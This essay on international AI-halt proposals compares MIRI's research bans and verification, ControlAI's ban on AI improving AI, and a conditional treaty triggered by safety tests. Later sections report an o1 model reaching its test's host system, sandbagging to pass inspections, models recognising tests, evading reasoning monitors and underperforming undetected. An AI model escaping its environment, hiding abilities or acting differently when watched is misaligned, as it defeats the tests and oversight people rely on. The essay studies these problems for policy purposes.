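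A research division within the agreement's technical body would classify all restricted research as either "controlled" or "banned". Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Governments would have to prohibit and prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. These rules are broad so that some government is still responsible when a company in one country hires a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third.

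The whitelist of approved methods for medium-sized training runs would help to enforce these bans. A new method in the code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Inspectors would only have to check whether an unfamiliar technique was on the list, not judge whether it was dangerous.

Researchers would have more trouble knowing what they were allowed to study. The text relies on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", which the division would have to interpret, and it lets the division move the boundaries later. In the earlier *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the head of the new agency would have the same 30-day emergency power over these boundaries as over the training limits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher's 2026 study of enforcement, deliberately leaves open which research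 a treaty should ban.

### Who would be covered, and how inspectors would check

Scher and colleagues at MIRI think enforcing a research ban is feasible partly because few people can advance the most capable AI. The published lists of contributors to six leading models add up to 2,708 names. Allowing for companies that don't publish a list, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

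Wider definitions cover many more people. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ around a million. Several million people, possibly tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could plausibly track the few thousand people covered by a narrow definition, but not everyone who could test an idea at home.

Under Article IX, each country would set up or empower an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. International checks could include:

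- interviews with current and former researchers, conducted by the United States and China, which the researcher's own government could oversee;
- monitoring where people with relevant experience work;
- American and Chinese auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

Parts of this have precedents. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Placing auditors from a rival power inside a private software company would be much more intrusive.

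Scher's 2026 study lists 28 possible measures, including reviews of papers before publication, monitoring software on researchers' work computers, sting operations and lie detectors, whose reliability scientists have not established. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful against secret projects. For known organisations, he prefers AI review of their code, which could report a violation without showing trade secrets to a foreign inspector. Inspectors would still need proof that the review covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI.

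### Could a small group continue in secret?

A few researchers with ordinary equipment could probably escape all these checks. Scher cites a 2025 study in which his colleague Peter Barnett found that researchers had used less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The MIRI agreement would let anyone keep twice that capacity unmonitored.

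Scher's main reply is that a secret group would eventually need a big cluster to test its methods, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Almost all big clusters would be monitored, and inspectors there would look for unfamiliar methods. This argument fails if a government has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem for verification.

Scher also expects the law itself to deter most people, because researchers generally want legal jobs and investors would avoid a criminal activity. He guesses informally that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would stretch the 4.2 years in the first calculation to 42. Nobody knows whether progress would slow that much, but the example shows that a ban could gain a lot of time without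 catching every violator.

The MIRI researchers have no comparable answer for an entirely new approach to AI, which a few people might develop on common hardware without a large cluster. They say only that verifying the ban would take continuing effort and revision.

### Free speech and the "born secret" doctrine

Scher and colleagues cite nuclear weapons law as a precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about producing atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

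*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how Leo Szilard and other physicists withheld papers from publication around 1940, before the law required secrecy. One of these papers reported a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding research can evidently slow a rival, but much of the knowledge behind modern AI is already public or spread across many companies.

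An American court has directly considered the born-secret doctrine only once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked publication, reasoning that free speech did not protect information destructive enough to endanger life. A newspaper then printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule. Whether the doctrine is constitutional remains unresolved.

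A ban on publishing AI research would face the same problem. Mark and Scher call it a "classic prior restraint", a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional unless the government proves that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Nobody has demonstrated that AI could cause a catastrophe comparable to a hydrogen bomb, whose effects were well known when the government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from describing how one worked. A single paper on a more efficient training method would also contribute to an AI catastrophe only indirectly.

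Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech would protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. They expect courts to be more accepting of a licensing system for AI models, provided it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. The ban on publishing and teaching is therefore one of the parts of the agreement most open to legal challenge in the United States, one of the two countries whose participation is essential. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the born-secret doctrine is legally unsettled. They propose that an agency decide from day to day what counts as restricted, but this would not settle whether the agency has the legal power to restrict it.

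### The cost to science

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the ban will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within AI. The agreement explicitly permits research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. But a more efficient way to train a medical model might also work for a general one, so the division would have to judge such work case by case, and cautious universities might avoid it.

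A ban could also delay the safety research that is supposed to make it safe to lift the ban. Alignment researchers learn partly from experiments on capable models, and some hope to use more capable AI as an assistant. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems might be untrustworthy or unable to solve alignment, so relying on them would be a gamble with immense stakes. Their argument supports halting general AI, but a halt that lasts for decades could still delay safety research.

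Governments could also misuse the enforcement measures. Scher lists political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks, and leaves the design of safeguards mostly to future work. Scher and colleagues argue that a few people in control of a superintelligence would threaten freedom more than the agreement's inspectors would.

### When AI systems do the research

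Interviews and employment records are useful only while humans do the research. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying that the companies were close to fully automating it. If AI could do all the research, a secret project would need only a copy of the model and enough chips to run many copies of it. It would not have to recruit scientists who might reveal the project.

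Scher thinks one advantage of this is that people would object less to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of human scientists. Inspectors could scan what models were working on, or allow chips to run only approved models. Both measures would work only on chips that inspectors had already found, and users might disguise forbidden work as permitted work. Scher also suggests preventing developers from building models that can do AI research, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of the training data. He admits that no current test can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

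Scher and colleagues argued in 2025 that governments should halt development before AI could substantially automate research. Their draft provides no reliable way to recover a model with that ability once its weights have spread to people with unmonitored chips.

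## How could a rule forbid AI from improving AI?

The research restrictions in MIRI's drafts apply to both people and machines. In the version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article VIII obliges each government to prevent banned research by "any entity within its jurisdiction". *A Narrow Path*, the plan ControlAI published in October 2024, has a narrower rule that would let people keep improving AI but not use AI to do it. This would leave human researchers much freer, provided that someone could distinguish AI that does research from AI that only helps with it.

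### A plan for at least 20 years

*A Narrow Path* proposes three phases. In Phase 0, countries would immediately pass laws and set up regulators to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. In Phase 1, they would create international institutions to keep rivalry between states or secret development by smaller groups from undoing these measures. In Phase 2, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and predict what an AI system can do. They could then build "transformative" AI, powerful enough to change the economy but still under human control.

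Miotti explained the 20-year figure in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The plan assumes superintelligence could otherwise arrive in 3 to 15 years. Choosing a specific number made the drafters ask whether their measures would hold for that long, rather than whether they would help a little. Miotti also thought governments would need much of the time to build institutions, since such projects usually run late. Other AI development would continue, and he expected it to transform work and education within five to ten years.

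National regulators would be able to stop a training run, withdraw a company's licence, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve the company and auction its assets. Cloud companies would also have to be able to shut down a dangerous model. One reader of *A Narrow Path* worried that a company would hesitate to do this because of the cost, and suggested that the regulator should control the shutdown instead and pay damages if it was needless.

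Miotti's plan would require developers to get licences for advanced models and would ban anyone from using more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model. To allow for algorithmic progress, governments would also compare AI systems with human remote workers on the same tasks. Regulators would treat any system that outperformed the workers as having crossed a computation threshold, regardless of how much computation its training used.

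Two international bodies would support the national regulators. An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor stocks of chips and check that each country enforced the rules. A joint laboratory called GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development) would work under tight security and do more advanced research than private companies could. Once it had shown its results to be safe, it would share them with member countries, which would give countries a reason to join.

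The plan would also cap the computing capacity of each data centre, so that governments could calculate how long a violator would need to train a forbidden model. If the cap were 100,000 H100-equivalents, chips running at half their top speed, as in the calculations for the MIRI agreement, would perform about 10²⁰ operations a second. They would take about 3.2 years to reach 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the ceiling.

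### The prohibitions

ControlAI told the US government in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) that no person, company or government should try to develop or deploy superintelligence. Enforcing this directly would be difficult because nobody can measure a model's general intelligence. Miotti compares the situation to the study of temperature before thermometers, when people could only note how hot or cold something felt. *A Narrow Path* therefore also proposes prohibiting things that inspectors might recognise before anyone has built a superintelligence.

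**AI that can escape its environment.** Developers confine a model to certain software and hardware, and a model that can break out could get past any other safeguard. Miotti's example is a 2024 security test in which testers gave OpenAI's o1 model a hacking exercise that turned out to be faulty. The model gained access to the system hosting the exercise, started a new environment there and solved the problem in it. It did not leave the server, and people disagree about whether it broke out. Miotti wants independent inspectors to settle such questions. A company that found this ability in a model would have to remove or constrain the ability, or give up the model.

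**Unbounded AI.** Miotti wants developers to be able to state what an AI system will and will not be able to do before they deploy it, just as engineers can calculate how much traffic a bridge will carry before they build it. This is fairly easy for a network that only examines scans for cancer, or for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The developer of a general model would have to rule out specific dangerous or illegal abilities, for instance by showing that the training data contained no chemistry. Since current tests cannot rule out such abilities, a strict regulator could use this rule to block most general-purpose models.

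Miotti considers a ban on AI that improves AI necessary because self-improvement could make every other limit useless. In the example above, a data centre needed 3.2 years to reach ten times the ceiling. If AI systems discovered methods ten times as efficient, the same data centre could train an equally capable model in about four months without exceeding the ceiling. Miotti also fears that people could not follow the research if machines did it at their own speed.

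### What the ban covers

Miotti and his co-authors propose banning "found systems" that improve other found systems. The term is theirs, and it means AI that developers obtain through mathematical optimization instead of writing it by hand. Training a neural network is optimization of this kind, so every large language model is a found system. They limited the ban to found systems because programmers have long used programs to improve other programs, and they did not want to outlaw that.

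People could still improve AI themselves, and handwritten programs could still optimise other handwritten programs. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that AI developers could use AI to transcribe their meetings and Nvidia could use it to design chips. The exemption for chips is large because faster chips would let developers train more capable models. The MIRI agreement would restrict research on chip design, whether or not AI did it.

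When ControlAI published the plan, a reader objected that the self-improvement ban would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The drafters replied that their definition excluded most software and covered only a very small part of AI activity. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems are found systems. That makes the definition very broad, but the ban applies only when someone uses one found system to improve another. A bank could still use ChatGPT to answer customers, but the ban, read literally, would stop a hospital from using a coding assistant to build a neural network that looks for cancer, even though nobody fears that this would lead to superintelligence.

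Miotti accepts that any legal definition will have unclear cases and would leave these to the courts. Meanwhile, companies would need internal rules against self-improvement and would have to teach employees that it is dangerous. Relying on courts is risky because they usually rule after the event, and a company might have trained the disputed model long before the judgment. If the purpose is to prevent something irreversible, engineers need to know whether a project is legal before they start it.

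*The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's later campaign for national laws, takes a slightly different approach. It lists "automated AI research" among the dangerous capabilities and precursors of superintelligence that governments should prohibit. Before running an AI system, companies would have to show that it would not use forbidden capabilities. ControlAI has also drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

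If a rule banned models that can do AI research, rather than the use of models for that research, inspectors could test each model instead of watching everyone who uses it. But a model that is good at programming and mathematics already has many of the skills that AI research requires, so the rule could stop companies from selling models that most customers would never use for AI research.

### Three test cases

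An engineer at an AI company might use a coding assistant. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked Miotti about almost exactly this case. Miotti did not say clearly whether it would break the rule, calling it a matter of degree. He thought it would be a clear violation if GPT-4 helped "considerably" with the development of GPT-5.

A regulator would then have to decide how much help is considerable. The share of code that AI writes is easy to measure but can be misleading. A five-line change to the training method may affect a model's abilities more than ten thousand lines of routine code for moving files. The time AI saved on the project would be a more relevant measure, but a company cannot run the whole project twice to find out. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because finished code does not reliably show whether AI wrote it, and an engineer could consult a chatbot on a private phone.

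*A model that generates training data for its successor* fits the ban more closely. Suppose a model writes solutions to a million mathematical problems, a program discards the wrong answers, and the developers train the next model on the rest. The old model's output directly changes the new model's weights, and people may read very little of it. Under Miotti's explanation, one found system is improving another, even though people designed the process.

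A complete ban on training AI with AI-generated data would be almost impossible to obey. The internet now contains a great deal of text written by AI, so developers who train on recent web pages will include some of it by accident. A workable rule would probably have to cover only data that developers generate deliberately. Even this narrower rule would affect safety work, because developers use AI models to judge answers when they train other models to refuse dangerous requests. If the law exempted safety training, companies could try to use the exemption for other purposes, such as making a model better at programming, because the same technique works for both.

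*An agent that designs and runs training experiments* is the clearest violation. It proposes a change to the training method, writes the code, trains some small models, examines the results and chooses the next experiment. People may still set the goal and the budget, but the agent makes most of the research decisions. ControlAI's later list calls this automated AI research.

Here the law would be fairly clear, but violations could be hard to detect. The experiments can be small enough to stay far below any limit on training computation, so inspectors would have to examine what AI agents were doing. Auditors could study the records that a big company's computers would keep of its agents' work, but a small group with its own chips could delete such records.

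### Rules that require human approval

Other texts would allow AI to improve AI as long as people remain involved. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced one in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) encourages governments to enforce "red lines", or absolute limits, through national regulation and international cooperation. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new AI systems at least as capable as itself, without explicit human approval and assistance.

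The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 but leaves them to choose which ones. An explanatory page suggests, as one example, banning AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. Unlike the Beijing wording, this example does not require people to help with the work.

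Both rules would allow the engineer to use a coding assistant, and developers could probably approve a model's training data in advance. It is less clear whether the rules would allow the research agent. A manager might authorise a month of experiments with one signature. That would count as approval but hardly as assistance. Under the looser wording of the Global Call's example, the signature might be enough.

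*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* gives a reason to require more than a signature. If a paperclip-making machine cannot improve itself, a person has to notice that it is making too few paperclips and change it, which gives that person a chance to ask whether the improvement is a good idea. That chance is lost if the machine adjusts itself in response to its own results. The essay proposes a moratorium on AI systems that improve themselves or train other AI, but acknowledges that it is hard to define which systems those are.

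Requiring human approval protects mainly against AI that acts on its own initiative. It does less to limit speed, which is Miotti's main concern. People could approve every step of an intelligence explosion, especially if a competitor was close behind and they had no time to check the work properly. The Beijing rule is easier to accept than ControlAI's partly because it would let companies keep most of their current methods.

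### What a ban would have to stop in 2026

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* that self-improvement is already emerging as these companies automate parts of their own development.

Google DeepMind has released some of the most specific figures. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reported that the company had seen no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. Yet in an interview reported by The News International in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He meant that AI was helping people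 build its successors.

These statements are compatible, since AI might be making a large contribution to progress that would otherwise have slowed down. In court, Kavukcuoglu's remark would be strong evidence that the company had broken a ban on "considerable" help from AI. Under a rule that required only human involvement, the 88 per cent figure would be a reasonable defence, at least for those changes. The figure does not measure how much the humans contributed, which might range from days of work to a one-sentence instruction.

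The software developer Simon Willison described a chart on which OpenAI's AI spending per researcher rose nearly fourfold between July and late August 2026. Willison (2026) guesses that the increase began when employees gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending indicates how much researchers use AI, but not how much faster they make progress.

In 2024, a ban on using AI to improve AI would mostly have stopped companies from adopting new practices. Now it would take away tools that people use every day. It would also need a rule for models that AI has already helped to build. Outlawing those models might force companies to withdraw their best products, but exempting them would let the companies that had automated their research the most keep their lead.

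A complete ban on using AI in AI development would be the simplest rule to explain but the hardest to obey. A ban on only fully automated research would be much easier to obey. It would still affect current practice, because Google DeepMind's figures imply that around 12 per cent of code changes needed no human to steer or contribute. But companies could keep automating until people did very little, and inspectors would have to judge whether human involvement was still real.

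Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested a different rule in June 2026, in a post that Willison quotes. The company with the top-ranked model would promise not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. This doesn't quite follow, because a competitor could use the leading model to build a better one, and the restriction would then pass to that competitor. The rule would reduce the leader's advantage more than it would slow the field. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement and would prefer to open it to as many people as possible.

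Governments could also start by learning more about how much research AI does. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) recommends an IFP report on how the United States should prepare for increasingly automated AI research. He compares such proposals to giving a car more pedals and sensors, so that people could slow down or change direction in a crisis. A regulator enforcing a ban would need much of the same information.

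### Is self-improvement the right target?

The reader who called the self-improvement ban too unpopular or too weak also doubted that it would prevent many dangers the plan doesn't already cover. This reader preferred a less demanding plan that kept the other prohibitions and relied more on reacting to problems as they appeared. Salib, who expects AI systems to fear more powerful successors, also thinks regulators should focus more on other risks. But companies already instruct their models to help build new ones, so any such fear would slow progress only if the models refused or did the work badly.

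In June 2025 Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, hosted an event where participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* includes a summary of one entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who criticises the plan's vague definitions, the weak technical basis for its rules on AI capabilities, and its lack of sufficient incentives for countries to join. Giftson T proposes oversight that starts with chip manufacturing, and a moratorium on general AI until researchers have better tools for analysing it, but concedes that even these changes would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

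Sandbagging, when an AI system deliberately does badly in a test, is a particular problem for a rule that bans AI systems with certain abilities. A model that hid its talent for AI research could pass an inspection and then use that talent later.

The plan also needs national regulators who are independent of politicians, which would be hard to arrange in China. Local officials there might protect an AI company that brought investment to their region. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Inspections of Chinese nuclear power plants are a more encouraging example, because the International Atomic Energy Agency works there with Chinese agencies that are not independent of the ruling party.

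A more basic difficulty is that the ban would leave human researchers free to improve AI. Another reader of *A Narrow Path* considered this the plan's main weakness, since monitoring large data centres does not easily prevent the discovery of better methods. The threefold yearly fall in training computation that Ho and colleagues estimated was largely the work of people, and over 20 years it would add up to:

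3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion

A model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would then need about 3 × 10¹⁷, which one H100 could perform in five minutes. Nobody knows whether the trend could continue that long. But even if the required computation halved only once a year, it would fall about a millionfold in 20 years, and one H100 could train the model in 11 days. A ban on AI improving AI might prevent a sudden explosion in AI capabilities, but to keep superintelligence out of reach for two decades, governments would also have to slow human research or keep lowering the limits on computation.

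## Can a treaty wait until danger is detected?

The MIRI agreement and *A Narrow Path* would both restrict AI development as soon as governments adopted them. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed in TIME in November 2024, would delay the halt until AI came too close to escaping human control. It would work as follows:

1. Governments, including at least those of the United States and China, sign while AI is still far from that point.
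2. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models for governments, decide how close is too close.
3. Once AI gets that close, every member halts potentially unsafe training within its borders.
4. Members check on one another and try to make sure that nobody else builds uncontrollable AI.

The halt would not cover AI for single tasks, such as climate modelling. For general AI, the burden of proof would shift to developers once the halt began. They could continue to build it if they showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control of a model was below a set limit. Barten suggests a limit of 0.002 per cent.

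In their March 2025 paper, Scholefield, Barten and colleagues replaced this single alarm with continuous supervision. The institutes would set a threshold for training computation and test every model above it at intervals during development. Developers might also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below agreed levels. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to pause its development.

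Unreliable tests would affect the two versions differently. Suppose companies build three dangerous models, none yet able to do irreversible harm, and the tests have a 90 per cent chance of recognising each one. If a single finding halts all unsafe training, the chance of halting it is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9 per cent. If each finding stops only one model, the chance of stopping all three is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Both figures are optimistic because they assume the tests fail independently, but a flaw in the tests would probably affect all three models.

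### From company promises to a treaty

Barten built on a proposal by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They asked major AI companies to make "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific safety measures if it finds specific dangerous abilities in its models, such as copying themselves without human help, breaking into computer systems or making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. The commitments would apply until governments had completed their regulations.

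Bengio and colleagues recommended rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on such a policy. Bengio and colleagues also urged governments to prepare to halt development in response to worrying abilities.

Barten applies the same reasoning to states, but the proposed treaty is less specific. Bengio and colleagues wanted each company to say in detail what it would do and when. Barten acknowledges that "how close is too close" is a difficult question and leaves it to the institutes, arguing that someone has to answer it and they are best placed to.

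OpenAI has already acted on a commitment of this kind, its Preparedness Framework, which links levels of dangerous ability to required safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company isolated the model more strictly, monitored its use, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. It released the model in September 2026.

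The "if" part of the commitment worked, because OpenAI found the ability and acted on it. But the "then" part was a set of safeguards, and only non-compliant work stopped. If governments had signed Barten's treaty in 2024, the institutes would now have to decide whether such hacking ability brings AI too close to a loss of control, and nothing in the TIME proposal would settle that question.

In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil argued that voluntary commitments were not enough because they would let companies keep racing. They wanted governments to require evidence of safety before a company could proceed.

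### What other proposals have in common

Scholefield and colleagues based their treaty on their review of earlier proposals. Most of these use a threshold of training computation, but the thresholds vary widely. Miotti and Wasil's first threshold is 10²¹ FLOP, Bilge's is 10²³, one proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues is 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI's is 10²⁵, 10,000 times the lowest. PauseAI would also consider a model's parameter count and whether developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

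Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt a joint international laboratory like the one in Bilge's draft, so it would face the same audits as a company.

The proposals often combine tests of the models with audits of the developer's security and management. Nuclear regulators already carry out such audits, which include interviewing staff about their attitudes to safety. Scholefield and colleagues therefore think governments could require these audits soon, whereas model testing is still immature.

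Researchers disagree about what the tests should have to show. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need proof of danger before they intervene, and wants tests that nobody could dismiss. A model that answers biology questions correctly might still be of little use to a would-be terrorist, so a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make a biological weapon would be much more persuasive. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers. Ideally, developers would have to explain how their systems reach conclusions, but nobody can do this yet, so Miotti and Wasil accept that regulators may have to rely on broader risk assessments.

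Researchers also disagree about the form an agreement should take. Most who propose thresholds want a treaty. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend a framework convention, in which states first accept general obligations and negotiate the details later, as they did on climate change. This would be risky for a conditional treaty, because AI might become dangerous before governments agreed on what should trigger the halt. Other researchers consider any treaty unrealistic in the near future and would rather build on voluntary standards and existing institutions.

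The review ranks customs and financial records as the most feasible way to verify an agreement, followed by remote sensing (such as satellite images), inspections, and controls built into chips. A conditional treaty would need many of the same verification systems as an immediate ban, and they would have to be in place before danger is detected because governments could not locate the world's AI chips quickly.

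### Why sceptics might sign

Barten expected many people to reject an immediate pause, because human-level AI might still be a long way off and existing AI can do a lot of good. Someone who considers the danger remote, as LeCun did, would lose little by signing a treaty for a conditional halt, since they would expect it never to happen, while those who expect the danger soon would get a halt that governments had agreed on in advance. Barten thinks that after another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, a few months of training might be enough to reach human-level AI, which would leave very little time to negotiate a treaty from scratch.

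The MIRI researchers' own assessment supports this argument. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Promising to stop later would require less of both countries.

The 2025 version of the treaty would cost more at the start than the version in TIME. Developers would have to submit to audits, cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computation each one used, and governments to track chips. The cost would depend heavily on the threshold. By the Epoch AI counts given earlier, the institutes would have had 33 known models to test by mid-2025 at a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but more than 300 at 10²³.

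Signing early also does not guarantee that a government will comply later. Once danger was detected, all the losses from halting would come at once, and the country with the most advanced AI would have the most to lose. A reader of an Existential Risk Observatory summary made a similar objection, pointing out how hard it has been to get large economies to accept meaningful limits on carbon emissions. The reader also thought that leading states had recently become less willing to accept binding limits on AI.

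### Who would declare the danger?

Barten prefers public institutes because they are independent of the mostly private companies that develop AI. But the institutes may not be independent of their governments, which could cut an institute's budget, replace its director or ignore its report.

The institutes would also have unequal access to the models. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. The American institute would then test American models, and China would have to trust the results. It would be harder to arrange for a Chinese institute to test Chinese models, because China had no official national institute when the paper appeared, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

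Scholefield and colleagues propose that the institutes recognise one another's results. They describe the network as having the authority to pause development, but they leave enforcement to the member states. A government that rejected a finding against one of its own companies could therefore let the training continue, and the other members would have to apply whatever pressure they could.

The paper does not include a voting rule for when the institutes disagree. If every major institute had to agree, each leading country could veto declaring a danger, and training would continue until both the United States and China accepted that it was dangerous. The MIRI agreement's vetoes would have the opposite effect, because they would block training runs. If one institute were enough, a country that had fallen behind could declare a danger to stop its rival.

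Automatic triggers, like those that Bengio and colleagues recommend, would leave less room for political interference. Governments could agree in advance that a certain test score would require a halt. Companies might then train their models to stay just below that score, so the institutes would need to keep some tests secret and replace them often.

### Could tests find the danger in time?

Bengio and colleagues, whose paper inspired the treaty, doubted that tests could reliably rule out a dangerous ability. A model that fails a task in the laboratory may succeed when someone words the request differently, gives it better tools or trains it further. Some abilities become apparent only after a company has released the model. They therefore rejected the assumption that powerful AI is "safe unless proven unsafe".

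Testing during development, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, would catch some problems earlier, but it has practical difficulties. If a training run lasts 90 days and each round of tests takes two weeks, the model will have completed almost another sixth of its training by the time the testers report. The developer could pause training until each report arrives, but thousands of expensive chips would then be idle. Tests of a half-trained model may also miss some of its potential, because post-training brings out abilities that are hard to see before it. Testers would need to do some of that post-training themselves, which is one reason Scholefield and colleagues want them to have deep access to the model.

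Barten's limit of 0.002 per cent a year, or one loss of control in 50,000 years for each model, would also be hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that models meet it, testers would need about 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control, added up across comparable models (3 ÷ 0.00002). Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of rare accidents from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, but nobody can do the same for a neural network. Bengio and colleagues call rigorous risk assessment for frontier AI an open challenge.

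Even if developers could prove they met the limit, the risks would add up. Fifty models exactly at the limit would together carry a risk of about 0.1 per cent a year, or 2 per cent over 20 years, if their risks were independent. A treaty would therefore also need to limit the total risk.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Nolan (October 2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. A model that recognises tests might behave well only while it believes people are watching.

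The problem has become more serious since then. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI found more such signs in the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz adds that the earlier model could already recognise tests without mentioning it, so counts based on what a model writes may be too low.

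Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a particularly direct problem for tests of how a model tends to behave. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks, but warned that evaluation awareness limits what such results show, and that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

Tests of what a model can do are less vulnerable, because a model cannot fake a successful cyberattack. However, it can deliberately fail. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. The experiments pushed the model to evade the monitors, so they do not show that it would do this on its own initiative.

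An alarm based on demonstrated abilities would therefore be more reliable than one based on apparent intentions. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, found that GPT-6 Astra could carry out supply-chain attacks in simulations, inventing false identities and inserting malicious code into shared software, so a public body can evidently detect a serious ability in a leading model. It is much harder to establish that a model is harmless when tests find nothing alarming, yet a conditional treaty would let training continue on the basis of those tests.

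Testers can compensate somewhat by examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and by monitoring its actions. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra was easier to monitor by its actions than its predecessor, even though its reasoning had become less revealing. Bengio and colleagues recommend large safety margins, so that a halt would begin well before the dangerous level. But an earlier halt makes the treaty less attractive to the sceptics it is meant to win over.

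### The case against waiting

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would rather stop too early than wait for abilities to appear that nobody can reliably predict. They propose a fixed limit on training computation, which inspectors can check without judging what a model might do.

Their other main argument is that stopping further training after the alarm is not enough if a dangerous model already exists, because people can still run it. Governments would have to control inference as well, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Barten's halt covers only training. Drafters could add a duty to withdraw dangerous models from use, but this would fail if someone had already stolen or published the weights.

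The same applies to models that can do AI research, because their owners could keep using them to find more efficient methods during a halt. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement on the company's own scale, and it was the first model with that rating that OpenAI released to the public. The rating does not mean that the model can fully automate research, but a treaty signed today would already leave less time to detect the danger than one signed in 2024.

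Waiting would also make verification harder, because the number of AI chips keeps growing. Scher and colleagues also think governments could start building large secret data centres once they understand the military importance of superintelligence. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought such sites probably did not exist yet.

Supporters of a conditional treaty can answer the last point fairly well. The 2025 version would have governments track chips and inspect facilities from the beginning, so the means of enforcing a halt would be in place before they were needed. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar in an appendix. Governments would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement, taking each step when they were willing to, without waiting for a test result.

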